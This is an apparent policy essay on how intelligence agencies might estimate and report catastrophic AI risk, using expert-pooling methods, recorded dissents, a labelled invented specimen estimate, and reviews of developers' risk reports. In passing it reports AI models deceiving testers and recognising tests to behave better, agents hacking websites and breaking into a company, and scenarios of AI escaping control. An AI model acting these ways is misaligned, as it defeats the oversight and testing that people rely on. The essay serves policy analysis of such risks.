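Lohn uses the two groups from the adversarial collaboration to show that a single probability can leave out how much an expert thinks she knows. He gives their probabilities of extinction by 2100 as 25 percent for the concerned group and 0.1 percent for the sceptics. An expert who thinks she has all the relevant evidence, and that most of it points against extinction, could reach 25 percent with the assessment [0.25, 0.75, 0], written in the order C, N, I. Someone who knows almost nothing could reach the same figure with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Plausibility is 25 percent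 in the first case and 99.7 percent in the second, so an official would have much more reason to pay for research in the second.

The two groups could even agree on how strong the evidence for extinction is. If the sceptics' assessment were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both would have a Belief of 0.05 percent, but their probabilities would still be 0.1 and 25 percent. They would disagree about the evidence against extinction and how much is unknown. Nobody asked the groups for this breakdown, so it is only a possibility.

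The method also gives ways to combine experts' assessments. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident that a catastrophe will happen. The analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean. If they are evidence against a catastrophe, she multiplies the two assessments, which gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and 0.29 for conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest, so 0.03 becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042.

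The analyst may instead treat the remainder as ignorance, or decide that each expert is only 30 percent reliable and move the other 70 percent into ignorance. If both have read the same evidence, she should use logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. These choices change the result a great deal:

| What the remainder means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
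| Evidence against | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 8% | 59% |
| The same, but both used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5% | 75% |

Dempster's rule gives 4 percent, which is lower than either expert's own figure, because it treats the two figures as independent evidence against a catastrophe. AI experts read many of the same papers, so the last row is probably the best guide for them.

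Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something nobody can know. The probability formula also requires an assumption about what the analyst doesn't know. For the assessment [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it gives 25 percent, but dividing the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give almost 50 percent.

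High Plausibility is also a weak reason to act. Dangers that nobody has studied will all have a Plausibility near 100 percent, and a government cannot prepare for all of them. Lohn expects high Plausibility figures to encourage more aggressive policy, which would be a mistake if the figures reflected only a lack of study.

In the most useful part of his proposal, policymakers would still ask for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. A confidence rating of "low" does not separate the two. Analysts could include both answers in an estimate without adopting any of the rules for combining experts' judgments.

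### Scientific consensus, or plans for the bad case

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University would give more of the work to scientists. He argues that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should organise the search for consensus on AI policy. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts, already summarises the evidence, but he knew of no established process for getting researchers to agree on what the evidence means. He wrote before the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI.

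His model is the United Nations climate panel. The scientists who write its reports try to reach agreement by argument rather than voting. If they can't agree, they express the uncertainty in standard likelihood terms and can describe competing interpretations. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. This process resembles how agencies coordinate an intelligence estimate, except that the scientists publish their evidence.

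Bommasani's examples of where to start are mostly questions that research could help answer, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its danger. A scientific body would probably answer these better than intelligence agencies would. He acknowledges that the climate panel's search for agreement may have led it to play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Companies also fund much of the conference and employ many of the people who attend it.

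A different approach is to prepare for bad cases without first agreeing on how likely they are. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an article on the website of the research institute RAND, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders need plans they can adapt, whether or not they expect much from AI. Past administrations could see the trends behind the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms these events might take.

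Weinberg described engineers doing something similar. An engineer who is unsure how a new alloy will behave makes the part strong enough for the worst conditions she can imagine, as far as her budget allows. Because the budget is limited, someone still has to decide which bad cases to design for.

Even a very rough probability can help officials decide whether to take a precaution. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the precaution costs $1 billion, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the disaster is above 0.02 percent. An official who puts the chance at 0.1 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent should both buy it. If it costs $100 billion, the chance has to be above 2 percent, so only the second official should buy it. Governments can therefore take cheap precautions without settling the dispute over probabilities, but they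 cannot avoid the dispute when they consider something as costly as halting AI development.

### Does a formal judgment give opinion too much authority?

A panel of officials could judge AI risk in an intelligence estimate, but one objection is that this would make guesses look like findings. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that figure was about a thousand times too high for her to call herself an optimist.

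Confidence ratings and recorded dissents, which a survey median lacks, reduce the danger. But they work only if readers see them, and headlines about Covid-19 sometimes left out the caveats.

The objection applies most to the mysteries, where the writers may know no more than other well-informed people. It is weaker for secrets if the writers have information that others lack. It hardly applies to test results, which an estimate can simply report, along with who ran the tests.

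Weinberg's argument raises a problem for secret estimates. He thought that scientists' opinions carry less weight once a question goes beyond science, and that the public then has a right to join the debate. He regarded public pressure as one likely reason that American reactors had more safety systems than Soviet ones. The public could not take part in that way if the government's judgment of AI risk were classified.

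### Would it discourage research?

Another objection is that officials who already have an authoritative answer may see less need to pay for experiments. When Weinberg's essay appeared, Harvey Brooks replied in his letter *Science and Trans-Science* that Weinberg had confused questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. Mazur made a similar distinction in *Disputes Between Experts*. If officials treat all of AI risk as a question science can never answer, they may neglect research that could have settled some of it.

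Small experiments had cast doubt on the emergency cooling systems of American reactors. Weinberg thought further experiments could settle the matter, but he feared that political pressure would force a decision before the scientists had finished.

Analysts writing an estimate can name the missing evidence and say how far it would change their judgment. Researchers would then know which results policymakers need. Jackson and colleagues have begun to sort the open problems by whether they stem from missing data, disagreement about concepts, or a lack of suitable institutions. But listing the problems does not get the research funded, as the neglected gaps in the Covid-19 intelligence showed.

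Research may also narrow the dispute less than people hope. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and experts put the chance of each, given the ones before it, anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe then range from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. If experiments fix one of the three chances at 30 percent, the range narrows to 0.3 to 7.5 percent. The highest estimate drops from 125 times the lowest to 25 times. That is progress, but the people at either end would still want very different policies.

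The objection is therefore serious for the parts of AI risk that researchers can test, or could test with methods nobody has invented yet. It matters much less for decisions that governments have not made, or for a company's secrets, which outsiders learn through disclosure, inspection or spying.

### Is anybody hiding the answer?

The third objection is that intelligence agencies specialise in finding out what adversaries conceal, and nobody is concealing whether AI will cause a catastrophe in 2045. This is true of the mysteries. It was also true of whether Iran would eventually build a bomb, and the agencies still had to give a judgment. But leading academics may judge such broad questions as well as the agencies can. The objection is therefore a reason to bring in outside experts or let somebody else write that part, but not to leave out likelihoods or dissents.

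It fails for facts that companies and foreign governments hide, because assessing those is close to the agencies' ordinary work. Reports from inside a foreign laboratory need the same checks on sources as reports about a weapons programme.

Interpreting tests of AI systems also takes judgment, though this is less obvious. Lohn cites evidence that AI models that behave deceptively continue to do so about 85 percent of the time. If a system can deceive its testers, a good result may be misleading, so researchers need some of the caution that intelligence analysts apply to a doubtful informant. That caution can go too far, as it did when analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation of its aluminium tubes. Anyone who thinks an AI system may be faking good behaviour should say before the test what result would reassure them.

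## What have intelligence agencies said about AI risk, and how free are they to say it?

In their latest public survey of threats, American intelligence agencies wrote two sentences about keeping control of AI and gave no probabilities. Britain's cyber security agency has been more precise, but only about cyberattacks. The American agencies may have said so little because they see little danger, because they regard parts of the subject as outside their job, or because they hesitate to publish judgments their superiors would dislike.

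### The 2026 threat assessment

The March 2026 Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) devotes about one of its 34 pages to AI. The agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and write mostly about which country will lead in it. They describe China as the most capable competitor and say it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They also note that AI has influenced the choice of targets in recent wars and could help design weapons.

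Two sentences concern control. In the first, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". This is advice about what people should do. In the second, they warn that military and intelligence uses of AI need "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them broadly. They don't explain in either sentence how people might lose control or how likely that is.

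The passage on AI contains no likelihood terms, although the agencies use them freely elsewhere. They write that Beijing "probably" will keep working towards unification with Taiwan without a war in 2026, and that instability in countries such as Cuba and Haiti "almost certainly" will continue. The document has no confidence levels or dissents on any subject, so a reader cannot tell whether any agency wanted stronger or weaker language about AI. It also mixes "likely" with "probably", which belong to different sets of terms in Directive 203, without the explanatory note that the directive requires.

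Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, went further than the written assessment when she presented it to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. In her prepared remarks, published in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), she referred to machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This describes AI itself as a possible source of harm more plainly than the written text does. She also said that AI would "likely" accelerate cyber threats, while the written chapter on cyber threats does not mention AI. Gabbard presented her remarks as the agencies' assessment, but neither claim appears in the text they published.

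### Does silence mean that the agencies see no danger?

The agencies did not mention human extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) interprets this omission as a considered judgment that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there", and he agrees. He distrusts both the AI companies that warn of catastrophe and the critics who dismiss the warnings, because each side would profit from the rules it favours.

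The assessment's stated scope weakens his reading. The agencies wrote that they were concentrating on "the most direct, serious threats to the U.S. primarily during the next year". An analyst could think an AI catastrophe quite likely this century and still leave it out of such a document. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 percent. The chance within one year would be smaller still, and Directive 203 has no term for a probability that low.

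But the agencies did look further ahead on some subjects. They projected that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also described the danger from a quantum computer that could break current encryption, though no country has built one. They could have included a paragraph on loss of control if they had thought it equally pressing.

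The silence is therefore weak evidence for Klippenstein's view. Suppose agencies that saw little danger would leave extinction out of a one-year survey 95 percent of the time, and agencies seriously worried about the 2040s would leave it out 70 percent of the time. A reader who began with even odds should then raise the probability that the agencies see little danger to about 58 percent.

The agencies left out other dangers too. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, points out that they named neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking operations against American infrastructure that they presumably still consider dangerous. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), they also wrote nothing meaningful about AI in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence chiefs had discussed at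 the 2024 hearing. After that hearing, the Trump administration dismantled much of the government's work against misinformation, so the agencies may have dropped the subject for political reasons, whatever they thought of the danger.

Klippenstein also cites a Department of Homeland Security threat assessment from autumn 2024, two years before his article. It lists dangers such as cybercrime and the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons. His other source is a RAND report, whose researchers wrote that AI adds "entropy and chaos" to existing problems and that this does not require superintelligent systems. The passage describes the harm that weaker AI can do and leaves open what a more capable system might do.

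*Global Trends 2040* (2021), one of the long-range forecasts that the National Intelligence Council published every four years, listed runaway AI among the existential risks that technology might create, along with engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It described such events as improbable and hard to forecast, and gave no figures. In August 2025 Gabbard closed the group that wrote the forecasts. Her office claimed that the draft of the next edition broke analytic standards to push a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. The closure left the Council without a regular place to discuss dangers that are decades away.

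### What Congress has asked for

Congress came closest to ordering an official estimate of catastrophic AI risk in 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. According to Klippenstein, the act required the executive branch to examine everything that might end civilisation over the next thirty years. RAND, a research institute, wrote the resulting report for the Department of Homeland Security, so the heads of the intelligence agencies did not have to accept or dissent from its conclusions.

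None of the eleven AI sections in the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027, S. 4615, requires an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill describes narrower tasks. Under section 709, the Director would have to analyse the risks of an export licence for AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it. Under sections 707 and 708, the agencies' research arm would study how the agencies' use of AI could accidentally escalate a conflict, and what might happen when hostile AI systems interact with their own. The House committee's version would promote the agencies' use of AI and give them a chief AI officer, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

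Congress could order an estimate on AI risk, as it did on Iran in 2007. The agencies might also write one in secret. In the threat assessment, they told policymakers that the Council could provide more information in a classified setting.

### Britain's forecasts of AI and cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published likelihoods for one kind of AI danger, cyberattacks. In *The Near-Term Impact of AI on the Cyber Threat* (2024), it judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. In *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027* (2025), it judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve.

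Britain's official yardstick defines "unlikely" as roughly 25 to 35 percent and "realistic possibility" as roughly 40 to 50 percent. The Centre was therefore telling network managers that there was perhaps a 30 percent chance of fully automated attacks within about twenty months. That is high enough to prepare for, but a reader who saw only the word "unlikely" might not have realized it.

Evidence against the forecast soon appeared. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign, with people intervening at only a few points. Because the Centre had given a likelihood and a date, outsiders could compare its judgment with events, which they cannot do with the American agencies' advice to keep humans in control.

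The Centre had an easier question, because its staff deal with cyberattacks all the time and could watch attackers adopt AI step by step. Nobody has a comparable record of catastrophic losses of control. But the British example shows that an agency can publish likelihoods about AI without revealing secret sources.

### What security officials say for themselves

Officials answering a survey can give opinions that their agencies have not published. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research institute. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, supported the project. The Institute for Security and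 Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

Dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 percent or more (DiMolfetta 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. As a group, they preferred more caution in AI development and did not want to prioritize highly autonomous general-purpose systems. They also agreed that the government lacks independent capacity to test AI systems.

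In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, emphasise another result, that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. This is less informative than it sounds, because each person chose both numbers. The majority would include an official who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent and would accept only 0.01 percent, but not one who thinks it is 20 percent and would accept 25 percent.

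Shanahan and Reiner also write that the sample size was designed to keep the group from leaning too far in either direction. Size alone cannot do this, because if worried officials are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about losing control of AI, a thousand answers will be as skewed as a hundred. The Harvard event showed how much the choice of audience can matter.

The survey does not replace an estimate, because the respondents did not have to examine the same intelligence, defend their figures to colleagues or speak for an agency. But only agencies can dissent from an estimate, so a survey may reveal doubts that coordination hides. The figures are another reason not to be reassured by the threat assessment's silence, although some respondents have left government and many probably never worked in intelligence.

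The respondents disagreed about what form a loss of control would take and whether anyone would notice it before it mattered. This would be a serious problem for analysts writing an estimate, who could not simply promise to revise their judgment at the first sign of trouble, because the experts do not agree on what that sign would be.

### A remit limited to foreign threats

The agencies might lack the authority to judge all AI risks. The National Security Act currently defines "national intelligence" broadly enough to cover domestic threats to the United States. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Section 609 of S. 4615 would limit that term to intelligence involving foreign threats, and would limit "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

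The effect on AI would depend on where a danger came from:

| Event | Likely to count as a foreign threat? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory loses control of an AI system | Yes |
| Foreign spies steal an American company's model | Yes |
| A terrorist group abroad uses an American model to design a weapon | Yes |
| An American company loses control of its own system by accident | Probably not |
| An American company's system escapes and attacks computers abroad | Unclear |

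American companies build many of the most capable systems, so the fourth case could be a large part of the total risk. Suppose analysts judge that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 through foreign threats, and that purely American accidents add an independent 2 percent. The total is almost 4 percent. A reader who took the agencies' figure for the whole risk would underestimate it by about half, even if the analysts were right.

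The limit has a good purpose. In the 1970s the Senate's Church Committee documented how the intelligence agencies spied on American citizens, including civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. Other sections of the bill would bar the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting intelligence on Americans and state that the Director has no police or subpoena powers. The usual intelligence rules treat American companies as "U.S. persons" too. Few people would want the CIA to recruit informants inside an American firm because its product might be dangerous.

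Section 609 would also confirm that the Director may share intelligence with other federal agencies. A civilian body could therefore judge the domestic part of the risk and use the agencies' work on the foreign part. If the agencies wrote an estimate alone, they would need to state in the first paragraph that they had left out American accidents, because readers of the 2007 estimate on Iran overlooked a footnote that limited what "nuclear weapons program" meant.

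### What the agencies could learn from AI companies

Section 701 would create a three-year pilot programme at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would share intelligence and threat information with the developers of the most advanced AI systems. A company might learn, for example, that a foreign service was trying to steal its model. As the committee summarises it, the programme mainly lets the government inform companies, and it gives the agencies no right to inspect a company's systems or incident records.

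The committee separately tells the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to set up exchanges in which they brief AI companies and researchers and ask them to volunteer information on five subjects, including misuse of their products by foreign adversaries, theft of technology and sabotage. All five concern foreign activity, so a company that caught its own model deceiving its testers would have no reason to report it under this arrangement unless it suspected foreign involvement.

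Other parts of the bill could make analysts better informed. Section 704 would give private and academic researchers a place to study AI security, including by testing models before release. Section 605 would send intelligence employees to work temporarily at technology companies. The committee also favours faster security clearances, or one-time access to secrets, for leading AI developers and researchers, mainly to counter foreign threats. People with such access could also criticise a draft estimate, which outsiders had no chance to do with the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

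None of these measures would require a company to disclose an accident. Keeping the exchange voluntary makes some sense, because companies may share more with officials trying to protect them than with officials investigating them. But a company that chooses what to report will probably leave out whatever might lead to restrictions on its products. Analysts would have to treat its reports as coming from a source with a motive, and list in the estimate any information they requested but did not receive.

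### The Venezuela memo

A dispute in 2025 tested whether the agencies could deliver a judgment the president did not want. That March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, claiming that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. In a memo of 7 April, the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States.

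The FBI partly dissented. Its analysts agreed with the main judgment but thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate to the United States and used them as proxies there and in several South American countries. The other agencies doubted the reports behind this view. The memo therefore showed that even the FBI did not support the president's full claim. A reader who knew only that the FBI had dissented might have assumed that it did.

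The New York Times later reported on emails that Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, had sent while the analysts were working on the memo. He asked for some rewriting so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and published it on 5 May. Later that month Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the Council's acting chairman, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was working to end the politicization of intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, replied that without evidence to justify the dismissals, the agencies' staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

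Nobody has proved that the memo caused the dismissals, but analysts may become more cautious anyway. That effect could be hard to detect, as it was in the argument over pressure on analysts in 2002. An analyst who expects trouble can choose a vaguer phrase or propose a safer subject without falsifying anything, and officials will never see an estimate she decided not to suggest.

In the 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community described Tren de Aragua's crimes and its spread through migration, but did not repeat the claim that Maduro had directed it. The text does not show whether the analysts were standing by their judgment or avoiding the subject.

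### Iran and the wording of public assessments

Another dispute began in June 2025, after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites and Trump declared them "obliterated". In an early assessment obtained by the press, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by only months. Officials dismissed the assessment partly because the agency had low confidence in it. That was a fair reason to wait for better evidence, but it did not support Trump's more extreme claim. In August the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, fired the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, citing a loss of confidence in him.

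In her prepared remarks of March 2026, during a new war with Iran, Gabbard described Iran's uranium enrichment programme as "obliterated", the president's word, and said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the 2025 strikes. In the written assessment, the agencies reported that before the new war Iran had intended to try to recover from the damage. The two statements are compatible, since a government can intend to rebuild without having started. But they suggest different degrees of urgency, and someone who read only one would have missed half of the judgment.

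The written assessment also contains praise for the president that the analysis does not need. The agencies credit "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border" with a fall in migration, and his intervention with calming a crisis between India and Pakistan. Gabbard told the senators that the assessment followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy. A president is entitled to tell the agencies which subjects matter most to him, but if his strategy treats AI mainly as a contest with China, an assessment that follows it will probably give more space to that contest than to AI accidents.

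The Director can also influence public debate by choosing what to declassify, as Gabbard did with the Covid-19 records. The Senate Intelligence Committee complains that it has not received timely notice of such decisions. Section 307 of its bill would require the Director to notify the intelligence committees when she uses her power to declassify properly classified information. Congress could then ask for the material she had left out, including any dissents.

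### Jay Clayton's two jobs

In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, who succeeded Gabbard, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). Clayton therefore oversees the agencies that would assess AI risk while also leading a presidential body on AI.

The conflict is easiest to see if the force helps to make AI policy. Suppose its plan relies on American companies training more capable systems quickly, and the Council judges in a draft estimate that this would make a catastrophe much more likely. Clayton would have to approve criticism of his own plan. Without ordering anyone to change the draft, he could ask for more evidence for that judgment than for the others, or decide that the time was not right for an estimate. He could also have a reason to favour a frightening estimate, if he wanted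 more money and authority for the force.

Recorded dissents would give only partial protection, because the main text would still be Clayton's and the Council could leave dissents out. The president can also fire the agencies' heads at any time. An official who objected would be contradicting both the Director and the person leading the president's work on AI.

Congress faced a similar problem after the invasion of Iraq, when it split the two jobs George Tenet had held, running the CIA and leading the whole intelligence community. Tenet had to choose between his own agency's analysis and that of other agencies. Clayton's position is in some respects more awkward, because he may have to choose between analysis and a policy he is responsible for.

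There is also a reasonable case for combining the roles. An estimate is useful only if it answers the question officials face, and Treverton thought the 2007 estimate on Iran failed partly because it didn't. Clayton should know which decisions about AI are coming and when the president needs a judgment. He can direct all 18 agencies to look for missing evidence, which might have helped with the neglected gaps in the Covid-19 intelligence. AI companies may also speak more openly to someone who has the president's attention.

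The combination could even ease the problem of remit. If section 609 became law, the agencies would study foreign threats while the force might deal with accidents at American companies, so one person would see both parts of the risk. But he would have to keep the two parts separate, because the agencies should not use information that companies give the force to get around the limits on domestic intelligence.

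These benefits depend mostly on Clayton knowing what policymakers need and telling the analysts, which he could do while leaving the conclusions to somebody else. For an estimate on AI, he could let the Council's chairman decide the main text and promise in advance to print any agency's dissent in its own words. The promise would not bind a later Director, but the agencies' heads and Congress would at least be able to see if it was broken.

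## What would an AI risk estimate with recorded dissents contain?

An estimate of AI risk would have the same parts as the 2007 estimate on Iran, but it would be harder to write because nobody has settled what the question means or which bodies should answer it.

### Deciding what counts as loss of control

Two bodies can disagree usefully about a probability only if they mean the same event. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions of loss of control and found no agreed meaning. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, defines it as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily require the loss to be irreversible.

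Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal use a much broader definition in a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such events are. Their definition includes any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". That has already happened. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), describes three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites during a test that had left them connected to the internet by mistake. An analyst using the senators' definition could put the probability at 100 percent, and a colleague thinking of human extinction could put it at 1 percent, without disagreeing.

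Stix and colleagues sort events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The incidents of 2026 look like deviations. These categories have no exact boundaries, so an estimate would need to add figures and a date.

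### A specimen

The following estimate is invented, including its figures and the bodies that disagree. "We" refers to the host, the office that coordinates the estimate and is responsible for its main text.

> *Question.* How likely is it that, by 31 December 2035, people will lose control of an AI system that then kills at least 100,000 people or causes at least $1 trillion in damage? People have lost control of a system if it acts against its developer's instructions and the developer cannot stop it within three days of first trying. *Key judgment 1.* There is a roughly even chance (45–55 percent) that people will lose control of at least one AI system by the deadline. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because several bodies' tests support it but took place in artificial conditions. No body dissents. *Key judgment 2.* It is very unlikely (5–20 percent, best estimate 10 percent)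 that a loss of control will cause harm on the scale in the question. We have low confidence in this judgment, because nobody has had to shut down a capable AI system that was spreading between data centres. We assume that companies and governments could usually do so before it caused that much harm. *Dissent by the Testing Institute.* The institute judges such harm unlikely (20–45 percent, best estimate 30 percent). It disputes our assumption about shutdown because it expects the developer to hide the problem at first and some governments to refuse to disconnect computers on their territory. *Dissent by the University Panel.* The panel judges that there is almost no chance of such harm (1–5 percent, best estimate 2 percent). It thinks shutdown would nearly always succeed, because a capable system needs large data centres, which are hard to hide. *Indicators.* In 2027, developers and several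 governments will try to find and disconnect a harmless test program hidden in commercial data centres. Success within two weeks would lower the Testing Institute's estimate. Failure would raise ours and the University Panel's. All three bodies will also reconsider if a developer conceals a serious incident from its government for more than a week.

The percentages are necessary because the official terms for the three views are "almost no chance", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". If the estimate gave only these terms, a hurried reader would think the bodies roughly agreed, although the highest figure is 15 times the lowest.

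All three bodies accept a 50 percent chance that people lose control, and differ only on how likely that is to cause harm on the defined scale. The host puts that likelihood at 20 percent, the Testing Institute at 60 and the University Panel at 4. Multiplying each by 50 percent gives the 10, 30 and 2 percent in the estimate. Better methods for preventing escapes would lower all three figures but leave the highest 15 times the lowest, so narrowing the dispute requires finding out whether shutdown works.

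The third indicator could come from developers' policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of progress to double, with automated research as a plausible cause. The bodies writing an estimate could adopt that threshold and say in advance how much crossing it would change their judgments.

### Turning three probabilities into one decision

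Officials may want a single figure. The plain average of 2, 10 and 30 percent is 14 percent. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The three probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 3 to 7. Their product is 1 to 1,029, and the cube root of that is about 1 to 10.1, or a probability of 9 percent.

Each method is defensible. The plain average suits an official who thinks one of the three bodies is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean is the simplest form of the logarithmic pooling that Lohn recommends for experts who have used the same evidence.

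The choice matters when officials decide whether to pay for a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $50 billion and would fully avert the harm, which officials value at $1 trillion. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of the harm is greater than 5 percent, which is the cost divided by the loss.

| Cost | Threshold | University Panel (2%) | Host (10%) | Testing Institute (30%) | Plain average (14%) | Geometric mean (9%) |
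|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 5% | No | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $120 billion | 12% | No | No | Buy | Buy | No |
| $200 billion | 20% | No | No | Buy | No | No |

At the 12 percent threshold, the decision depends on which formula an assistant used. At 5 and 20 percent, the two summaries lead to the same decision, but neither shows that one body would have decided differently. If the Testing Institute is right, an official who refuses the $200 billion precaution accepts an expected loss of $300 billion.

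Both summaries also leave out the option of finding out more. Suppose the University Panel thinks the shutdown exercise has a 10 percent chance of failing, the host 30 percent and the Testing Institute 80 percent. An official who trusts them equally would put the chance of failure at 40 percent. If the exercise fails, she should trust them in the proportions 10 to 30 to 80, which raises her own risk estimate from 14 to about 23 percent. If it succeeds, the proportions are 90 to 70 to 20, and her risk estimate falls to about 8 percent.

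Buying the precaution now would cost her $120 billion. If she waits for the exercise, she buys the precaution only if the exercise fails, and if it succeeds she accepts an expected loss of about $82 billion. Waiting costs her about $97 billion on average, so the exercise is worth up to $23 billion to her, provided the danger doesn't arrive first. She would not know to ask for the exercise if she had seen only the figure "14 percent".

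### Developers' risk reports and their reviewers

The nearest thing to such an estimate is a developer's report on the risks of its models, published with an outside review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". It was published in October 2025 with reviews by an internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR could read the passages Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked both sets of reviewers whether removing them was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

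METR's next review, in March 2026, covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw all five removed passages and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. They thought publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although some of the information in one passage could have been released with little downside.

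METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims from the company's tests. The model might have recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

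The review of May 2026 contains a sharper disagreement. Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50 percent chance. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the survey could not show whether the chance was close to zero or close to 50 percent.

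Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR did not think Anthropic's evidence was enough to show that the risk was very low, but it agreed with that conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

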